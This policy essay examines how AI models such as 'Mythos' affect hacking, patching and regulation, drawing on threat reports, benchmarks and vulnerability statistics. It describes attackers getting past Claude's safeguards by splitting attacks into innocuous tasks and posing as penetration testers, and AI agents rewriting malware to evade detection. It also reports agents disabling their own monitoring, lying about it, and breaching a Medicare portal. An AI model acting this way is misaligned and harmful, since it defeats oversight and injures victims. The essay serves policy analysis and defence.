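Carlini and colleagues give an anecdote in which Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to take control of software remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. If that result is typical, Mythos could greatly increase beginners' hacking ability. But these beginners were professional engineers at the company that built the model, and Carlini and colleagues do not mention how often such attempts failed.

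Benchmark scores can overstate how much AI helps attackers because they measure skills that many attackers don't need. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges. Criminals want easy money and can still get in through flaws that are years old, so they have little reason to develop zero-days.

The weakness in this argument is that the ability to write exploits also helps attackers use old flaws. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real-world harm comes from public vulnerabilities that many users have not patched. In Anthropic's April tests, Mythos wrote one complicated exploit for known Linux flaws in under a day, for less than $2,000. Such work had usually taken a skilled person days or weeks. A criminal who never looks for a zero-day could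 still benefit by attacking sooner after each patch.

Scores can also understate what an attacker could achieve. In AISI's simulations, models kept doing better as they processed more text, up to the limit they were given, and a rich attacker could pay for more. The tools around a model matter too. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models together with such tools and reported that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). Booz Allen has a commercial interest in offensive and defensive AI and urges the government to invest faster in both, so its rankings need more independent confirmation than AISI's.

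### What officials could rely on

When Bessent and Powell warned the banks on 7 April, the main public evidence was Anthropic's own report from that day. It was enough to justify a warning, which had little downside.

Bessent's remark in May about "a step change" has held up well for exploit writing. AISI had already found a marked improvement by then, and the harder benchmarks later confirmed it. He was also right that other companies would follow, and OpenAI arguably already had with GPT-5.5.

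Vance's concern about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants matches AISI's finding fairly closely, because these organisations often have the weakly defended networks that Mythos could attack. The evidence on water plants was thinner, because it came from AISI's industrial simulation, which no model had completed until May.

The tests give mixed support to the official who said during the Fable dispute in June that other companies' models were not threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. ExploitBench and Epoch's index, both public by then, put Mythos ahead of those models at writing exploits. But GPT-5.5 was not far behind, and anyone could use it, so an official worried about dangerous abilities behind imperfect safeguards had reason to ask about it as well. The benchmarks also did not measure what was immediately at issue in the dispute, which was how much help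 Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable by getting past its safeguards.

In June, Sacks estimated that China was six to nine months behind, which agreed with CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4's general ability. For hacking, however, the four-month gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 suggests that defenders had less time than he thought before attackers could download a model as good as the best American ones of the previous winter. Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench show that Chinese developers were taking longer to match Mythos at writing exploits.

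## What recorded attacks and crime figures show

Records of real attacks cover three problems that public debate often treats as one. Foreign governments use AI to spy, criminals use it to steal and extort, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have broken into systems with no criminal directing them. A policy that works against spies may do nothing to stop agents from breaking into systems on their own.

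### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The best-known spying case came almost seven months before the Mythos announcement. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

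The hackers had built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Once a person had entered a target, Claude mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. It needed human approval before breaking in, using stolen passwords to go further, or copying data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

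Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the company's research on dangerous model abilities, compared this to one person managing a team of ten. The percentage measures how much labour the hackers saved, not how often they succeeded. Most of the attacks failed, and Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the success rate was about 17%. Claude also invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check what it told them.

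These figures also don't measure how much AI helped the hackers, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into with its usual methods. Graham testified that the techniques were not fundamentally new, and the hackers relied mostly on open-source security tools. A well-funded group could probably have carried out the same break-ins with more people.

Some outside specialists doubted the account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes one who did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic had not named the victims or published technical traces, such as the internet addresses the hackers used, that would have helped other security teams look for the same intruders. Graham said the company had taken steps to share such traces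 with partners. The exact percentage depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs, but later cases make the overall account more believable.

### The December hearing

On 26 November 2025, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to testify about the report's implications, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025). Their letter to Anthropic's chief executive, quoted by CyberScoop, called the campaign "a significant inflection point".

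Two subcommittees held the hearing on 17 December and also discussed quantum computing and cloud services. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired it, said the aim was "not about slowing innovation" but warned, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed" (IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*). Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, criticised Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and urged Congress to renew the information-sharing law that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would later depend on.

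In his opening statement, Graham asked Congress to expand government-led testing of models, like CAISI's, and write it into law, improve the sharing of information about misuse, and help defenders get useful models. He did not ask for limits on releases.

### State hacking in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most extensive operation matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones.

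The Russian-speaking operator used AI agents to check whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to detect a tool, because the spies had to build another. Anthropic says automation could, "at least in theory", remove much of that delay.

The group also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi so that guests' devices connected to its servers. Microsoft had described this method in July, which independently supports part of Anthropic's account. Unlike the 2025 report, the new one includes technical traces that others can check.

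Another case comes closer to what officials feared from Mythos. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory and wrote working exploits for several kinds of equipment. It targeted about 50 organisations and obtained citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

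All of these hackers used Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which does not fit well with the anonymous claim in June that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Restricted access and stronger safeguards may have kept hackers from using the best models, but the cases show that hackers could do serious damage without those models.

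Google has seen similar interest among users of its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google's analysts thought building up such a stock of exploits would be impractical without AI.

### Crime for profit

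Criminals have adopted similar methods. In its September report, Anthropic describes several operators it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. These keys, along with others stolen from users of the code-sharing site GitHub, gave the operator access in most of its confirmed break-ins.

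Another affiliate broke into a company that provides online software to other businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations. These tokens let a user stay signed in without a password. AI agents did nearly all the work in this attack. In another case, the hackers started with one stolen token and had full control of a victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

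Most of these intrusions began with stolen login details, which supports Sanabria's argument that criminals seldom need zero-days. Exploit writing, the skill in which Mythos was furthest ahead, therefore had little to do with many of the thefts. AI helped more with the tedious work of sorting through millions of files and navigating an unfamiliar network.

Google's May report describes an exception, in which criminals planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular web tool for managing computers. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

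Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was Gemini. Its evidence of AI involvement was the code, which had a tidy, textbook style, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This evidence is sensible but indirect, and a more careful criminal could delete the comments. Google said this was the first zero-day exploit held by criminals or states that it believed AI had helped to develop, but there may have been earlier ones that nobody recognised.

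Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November, Google and its security firm Mandiant had found a framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues had warned about this use of old flaws.

### What investigators can see

A developer can monitor only its own users. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it sees only the use of Claude, and no developer sees what a hacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Attackers can also hide on a developer's own service by using stolen access keys. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using other customers' keys to Claude, so the malicious requests were mixed with legitimate ones.

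The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic says those in its September report "aren’t typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the company's broad conclusion that AI has erased state hackers' skill advantage. The cases show that some individuals and small groups can now run large campaigns, but not how many have tried and failed.

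A larger sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The data end just before the Mythos announcement, so they are a useful baseline, but a later rise in bans could reflect more customers or better detection rather than more misuse.

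Victims usually know even less than developers. Their logs may record which commands an intruder ran, but they seldom show whether a person or a model chose them. Very fast activity is a clue that a model was involved, though ordinary scripts are fast too.

The same problem affects the FBI's yearly internet-crime report, which is based on victims' complaints. People reported losing $16.6 billion in 2024, about 83% of it to fraud. Someone who paid a fake invoice can rarely tell whether a model wrote it. The FBI publishes each report the following spring, so its first figures for the months after April 2026 are due in 2027.

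### Counts of exploited vulnerabilities

Counts of vulnerabilities that hackers have exploited avoid some of these problems, since they don't require anyone to know whether AI was involved. The counts that two organisations published for 2026 give different impressions.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The data come from VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works. Newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of exploited to disclosed vulnerabilities fell by about a quarter (1.10 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.76).

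Google's figures are more worrying. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws per half-year | About 450 (July–December 2025) | 495 (January–June) | Garrity |
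| Median time from disclosure to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (January–June) | Garrity |
| Share exploited by the day of disclosure | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (January–June) | Garrity |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January–August) | Greig |
| All flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 (January) | 10,740 (August) | Greig |

Chance could explain VulnCheck's increase. If flaws came to light independently at a constant rate, the difference between two half-years would have a standard deviation of about

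√(450 + 495) ≈ 31,

and the actual difference was 45, or about one and a half standard deviations. Google's increase is too large to dismiss in this way.

The two organisations also count different things. VulnCheck includes old flaws if the first evidence that they were exploited is new, and a third of its list concerns website-building software such as WordPress and its plugins. Google's much shorter list seems to include only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period, so fast attacks on new flaws should affect its count more. Google's list also covers July and August, when more than 10,000 vulnerabilities a month became public.

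Both periods include three months before the Mythos announcement, and neither set of figures reports those months separately. Even a sharp rise after April would not prove that AI caused it. Researchers were disclosing far more flaws, partly because Project Glasswing paid for the search, so attackers had more to exploit. More people were also looking for signs of exploitation, and VulnCheck drew its first reports of it from 79 sources in the first half of the year.

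Google's analysts attribute the rise to hackers quickly turning serious flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think AI may be part of the explanation, because hackers could be using it to compare patched and unpatched software. That would fit the shorter median time in VulnCheck's data.

Garrity also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI. Hackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. They had exploited one of the 126 publicly catalogued flaws that he traced to Anthropic's work. He concluded that AI's impact had been "real but modest" and that AI-assisted discovery had so far been overhyped.

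His conclusion is reasonable for the first half of the year, and it carries some weight because VulnCheck sells information about exploits and would profit from alarm. But these figures measure how often attackers used flaws that AI had found, mostly for defenders, not how often attackers used AI themselves. Many of the flaws had also been public for only a few months, and hackers often take much longer to start using a flaw.

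### AI agents without a criminal behind them

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Not all of them involved hacking. Four days later, the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

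The incident with the greatest political effect happened in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

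Cases like this and the July break-in at Hugging Face showed officials a risk that their measures since the spring had not addressed. Those measures aimed to keep powerful models away from hostile people, which does not stop an agent from causing damage while its own developer is using it. The developer has to contain the agent, notice when containment fails and tell the victim promptly. In the Australian case, the government waited about three months to be told.

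Bessent's remark in September that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in reflected this change.

### Prosecutions

Section 4 of the June executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritize AI-aided hacking cases. By early December, the Justice Department did not appear to have publicly tied any prosecution to the order. Such cases are hard to count because prosecutors bring them under existing laws, and an indictment does not have to mention the order or AI. Six months is also a short time for a hacking investigation, especially one that crosses borders.

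American investigators probably cannot arrest many of the hackers in the threat reports, such as the Russian-speaking spies and the students in China. But some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates speak French and may live in countries that cooperate with American investigators. Anthropic banned their accounts and contacted government authorities, but its description of the case mentions no arrests.

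The main federal hacking law generally applies only when a person intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent breaks in during a task that its developer thought was harmless, prosecutors may have nobody to charge, although the victim could still sue.

### What prompted federal action

Fear of future attacks drove federal action much more than crime data did. The 2025 espionage campaign, a documented attack by a foreign state on some 30 organisations, led to a hearing, but Trump's executive order that December did not mention hacking. By contrast, officials warned the banks in April 2026 because of test results, when no attack using Mythos was publicly known.

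Google's report on the criminal zero-day appeared on 11 May, ten days before Trump was due to sign the first version of his order. It may have strengthened the case for acting, but the White House was already considering an order. In the June letter on Fable and Mythos 5, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models. Anthropic's longer list of cases, the news of the Medicare breach and most of the figures on exploited vulnerabilities came out after the government had acted.

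Acting on a forecast can be sensible when the possible damage is severe, as supporters of review argue. The later record should then affect how long the restrictions last, and so far it partly supports both sides. Sacks had asked for evidence of harm, and there is now plenty. But hackers caused much of the documented harm with stolen passwords and models that officials never tried to restrict. In those cases, better monitoring of ordinary models and protection of access keys would have helped more than holding back the newest model.

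Supporters of restrictions can answer that an absence of known attacks using Mythos is what a successful restriction would produce. The records can't show whether they are right, because nobody can observe what hackers would have done with open access to the model. Attacks using an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos would be more informative, but no Chinese open-weight model came close to that level in CAISI's tests up to July.

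## Whether holding a model back gives defenders a head start

National Cyber Director Cairncross said in September that the United States was "buying time". Defenders need that time to find flaws, write patches and install them before attackers get a model that can find and exploit the same flaws.

Defenders' head start lasts until the developer releases the model to the public or attackers get an equally good one elsewhere, whichever comes first. For example, if a rival released an equal model without safeguards after 60 days, a 90-day delay would give defenders only 60 days.

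### How fast organisations patch

Suppose organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days. By day *t*, the share they have patched is

1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

If *h* is 30 days, they have patched 50% after 30 days and 87.5% after 90. If *h* is 60 days, the figures are about 29% and 65%.

Real patching is often slower. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* estimates *h* at about 159 days for vulnerabilities of all kinds, based on more than 3 billion records from over 500 firms. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* covers a more urgent group, the flaws that CISA lists because hackers are already using them. In 2025, 35% of these flaws were still open 28 days after listing and 20.6% after 91 days, counting each flaw on each machine separately.

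| Patching speed | Patched after about 30 days | Patched after about 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Example, *h* = 30 days | 50% | 87.5% |
| Example, *h* = 60 days | 29% | 65% |
| All vulnerabilities, *h* = 159 days | 12% | 32% |
| Flaws hackers already use (measured in 2025) | 65% | 79% |

The last row does not fit the formula. Its 28-day figure implies a half-life of about 18 days, at which rate organisations would have patched 97% by day 91, but they had patched only 79%. After a year, 9% were still unpatched. Organisations quickly update the machines that are easy to patch, then leave those that nobody maintains or that are too important to switch off. Extrapolating from the first few weeks therefore overstates how much a longer delay would help.

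At the measured rates, extending a delay from 30 to 90 days would protect another 14 to 20% of vulnerable systems, compared with more than 35% in the two examples. The slower measured rate is probably the better guide for flaws Mythos has only just found, because organisations act fastest when they know attacks have begun. At that rate, a 90-day delay would protect more than two and a half times as many systems as a 30-day delay.

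Both estimates are generous because they assume a patch is ready when the delay begins. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch. That leaves 16 days for installation under a 30-day delay and 76 days under a 90-day one. With a half-life of 159 days, organisations would install the patch on about 7% of systems in 16 days and 28% in 76 days. Finding and checking the flaw would leave even less time for installation.

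High percentages can also give false comfort, since an intruder may need only one unpatched machine. If a company has ten machines and each independently has a 79% chance of being patched, the chance that all ten are safe is

0.79<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.09.

The calculations also depend on defenders having the model during the delay, and the two proposals differ in who gets access as well as in length. The May draft also provided for access by "certain critical infrastructure providers", according to Axios. The 30 days in the signed order are for the government alone. Officials could use them to scan important software, but most defenders would not start work until afterwards. For those defenders, the length of the partner stage matters more than the length of the review.

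### What Glasswing has repaired

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders use a head start well. Anthropic and the project's partners found flaws very quickly, but repairs to open-source software were much slower, according to figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text on a security mailing list.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May (Anthropic) | 2 November (Anthropic) |
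|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day over this period, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog. The outlook is somewhat better than that, because many reports were recent and maintainers will decide that some real bugs are not worth fixing.

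Of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported only 1,862, partly because of limited capacity. It had also reported flaws that no outside firm had checked. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Critics have used a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) repeats the figure of 217 in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

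*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the discrepancy. The lower number counts flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 counts those for which maintainers have released a patch. The dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Maintainers therefore patched about 200 more in two months, not 15. VulnCheck is still right that repairs lag far behind discoveries.

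Poor reports make the lag worse. Garrity found that, where the ledger gives both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. So many reports were arriving from all sources that, since 26 October, curl has accepted those of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them as soon as the maintainers can.

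Cornelißen argues that checking flaws more thoroughly before reporting them would help. His own small scanning effort reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with reproducible evidence, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in praising his method, and the projects he scanned may have been easier to work with. But he sent each project an average of eight flaws and Anthropic sent about seven and a half, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference in fix rates.

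Companies seem to patch their own code faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the ordinary model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

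By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based the number on a survey of only some partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. The number counts discoveries, and outsiders cannot see how many of the flaws partners have quietly repaired. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws reported in May had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Those results came only six weeks after the launch, but the partners' figures are still hard to check.

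### Gold Eagle's results

The government's clearinghouse was supposed to speed up this work, but the administration does not appear to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has helped fix. A CyberScoop commentary had warned that it could become a committee that discovers more problems than it solves unless officials designed it around patching.

Katie Moussouris, who had defended Anthropic in the Fable dispute, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles the reports did not have enough analysts. Unless the centre got more money, reports could wait there for weeks or months, which would use up most of a 30-day head start. She also urged the Treasury to record at the outset how quickly flaws were being fixed, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

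Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, saw more promise in the government telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Patching data from 2025 support his view, as organisations often left a flaw open for months even though a patch was available and they knew that hackers were using the flaw.

### Defenders outside the partner list

Anthropic had offered about 200 organisations access to Mythos by June. It wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. Even 200,000 would be about a thousand times the number offered access.

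Small organisations benefit when a partner repairs shared software such as a browser or an operating system. But no partner is likely to scan a county hospital's own booking system or check how a local water company has set up its network. These organisations gain least from restricted access, and Vice President Vance was most worried about them.

Holding a model back so that defenders can find flaws first may leave organisations that patch slowly worse off for a while. Attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was, and hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A hospital that installs the patch after five months could be in more danger during those months than if nobody had found the flaw. Restricted access is therefore most useful to organisations that patch quickly.

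A surge of patches can also overwhelm the people who install them. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that organisations closed each actively exploited flaw about as fast in 2025 as in 2024, with a median of nine days for those they did close. Yet the number still open after 28 days rose from about 80 million to 184 million, because far more were arriving. If an IT team can install 100 patches a week and 150 arrive, its backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 650 after three months, even if it works as fast as before. Qualys, where Abbasi works, recommends automated patching, which is a reasonable response but one Qualys has a commercial interest in promoting.

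Security researchers who want wider access also object to the safeguards on public models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that these safeguards "block most cyber work". The programme instead relaxes them for security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted. The Hacker News gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of 50 cyber tasks:

| Level of access | Tasks blocked |
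|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50, all on the first prompt |
| Defense Access, for incident response and analysing flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised test attacks | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. A developer can therefore give trusted defenders a model's full ability without giving it to everyone. A small utility still needs someone who knows the programme exists, can pass the checks and has time to use the model.

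A scanning service requires less of its users. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic began running Claude Security's scans on Mythos 5 in August. Customers submit code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic also allocated $35 million in usage credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. A dishonest customer could still learn about flaws in code that others use, but would not get Mythos's help in writing exploits, the task where its lead was largest.

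The case for wider access is strongest for organisations that maintain their own code, since they can fix the flaws a model finds. A small hospital running other companies' software probably needs help installing updates more than it needs Mythos. Experts Todd quotes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* welcomed faster discovery but thought repair remained the bottleneck.

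### How soon attackers catch up

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the skill. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking about four months after Opus came out. But in July, more than three months after the Mythos announcement, Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos at writing exploits.

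These estimates can replace *t* in the patching formula. With a half-life of 159 days, organisations would patch about 41% of vulnerable systems in four months, 69% in nine months and 80% in a year. The 20% still unpatched after a year would leave attackers many targets. Even the shortest estimate, four months, is longer than the proposed delays of 30 and 90 days, so on this evidence an equally capable open-weight model would not have appeared before either delay ended.

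Attackers can also find the same flaws without an equally capable model. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, VulnCheck had found more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, up from two in September. Some may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings. But if other researchers are finding many of the same flaws while the reports are pending, hackers probably are too.

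#### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could shorten attackers' wait for a comparable model. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

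If the agencies are right, a public release gives rivals material for their next model. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a rival that copies the coding skill could get some of the hacking ability too, even if Mythos blocks hacking requests. Holding the model back would then delay attackers' access to both Mythos and the rival models that copy it.

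Accounts differ on how much preventing distillation would lengthen defenders' head start. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Neither account settles the question, because the US official had a policy to defend and the two people may have wanted to protect the developers' reputation.

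#### Unauthorised access to Mythos

A private forum group got into Mythos itself in April, without waiting for a rival model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says the details remain unclear, and Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* says only that the users came in through "private channels". A developer can cut off users by shutting down their accounts, but not if they have stolen a copy of the model's weights. Neither outlet reports that this group did.

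The incident also illustrates the cost of a longer partner list. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over three months, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%

with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and Anthropic's security requirements may keep the true figure lower. A leak to a few people also does far less damage than a public release, unless those people work for a foreign intelligence service.

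### Weights that people have already downloaded

Commerce could force Fable offline in an afternoon because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can take an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 offline once people have copied it. Officials could press American websites to stop offering the files, but existing copies would keep working and foreign sites could supply more. Restricting American models does not remove abilities that hackers already have.

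Congress has treated downloaded Chinese models mainly as a risk to the companies that use them. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies of all sizes were adopting the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

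A ban might protect federal agencies from a model with hidden faults, but hackers in Moscow or Beijing would not have to obey it. It could also leave some defenders worse off, since Hugging Face needed a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in. A ban would be easier to justify if American companies offered defenders an open model of similar quality, which is presumably one reason for the chairs' last recommendation.

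Supporters of delay can accept that no one can control models that have already been downloaded. Their argument is about what the newest American model can do beyond those, and in July it was still much better at writing exploits. They can also point out that defenders do much of the urgent work early. In 2025 data from Qualys, organisations had patched 32% of actively exploited flaws within a week of CISA's warning, including some patched before it, and 65% within four weeks. A head start of a month or two is therefore useful even if another company then releases an equal model.

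The weakness of this answer is that each more capable model can find flaws its predecessors missed, so defenders may need a new head start before they have fixed the flaws found during the last one. Anthropic expects the problem to ease eventually, as developers use such models to catch flaws before releasing their software. Curl offers some support for this, since earlier AI tools had left Mythos little to find there. But 4,458 reported flaws were still not known to be patched in November, so most open-source projects in Anthropic's programme were probably far from curl's position.

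## Whether case-by-case decisions should give way to public law

Some critics of the administration agree that it may sometimes have to stop a dangerous model. But they want Congress to decide in advance who has that power, what evidence officials need and how a company can object. They disagree with Sacks, who would leave releases to developers, and with the officials who have relied on private requests and unpublished rules.

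### The case for a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of this argument. Adam Conner, who wrote it and heads the think tank's technology policy work, treats the June order against Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the unpublished review framework as parts of one system. "No single step creates a licensing regime," he writes, "but together they amount to one." He argues that officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress.

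Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He would have Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, but officials would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These conditions would apply whatever legal authority officials use, so a future Commerce secretary could not avoid them by using export law.

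People with different politics describe the system in similar terms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), calls it a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. He has a point about releases, since Biden's order only required companies to report.

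The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes fixes that would not need a new law. Under Trump's order, the NSA director decides both the standard for covered models and whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation would have the Pentagon appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the job an organisation does.

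The assessors would be independent of developers but less clearly so of the NSA, which is part of the department that would appoint them. They would also add a step to a review that lasts at most 30 days. The published criteria look like the easier improvement, since a utility could see whether it qualifies for early access and, if not, what it would have to change.

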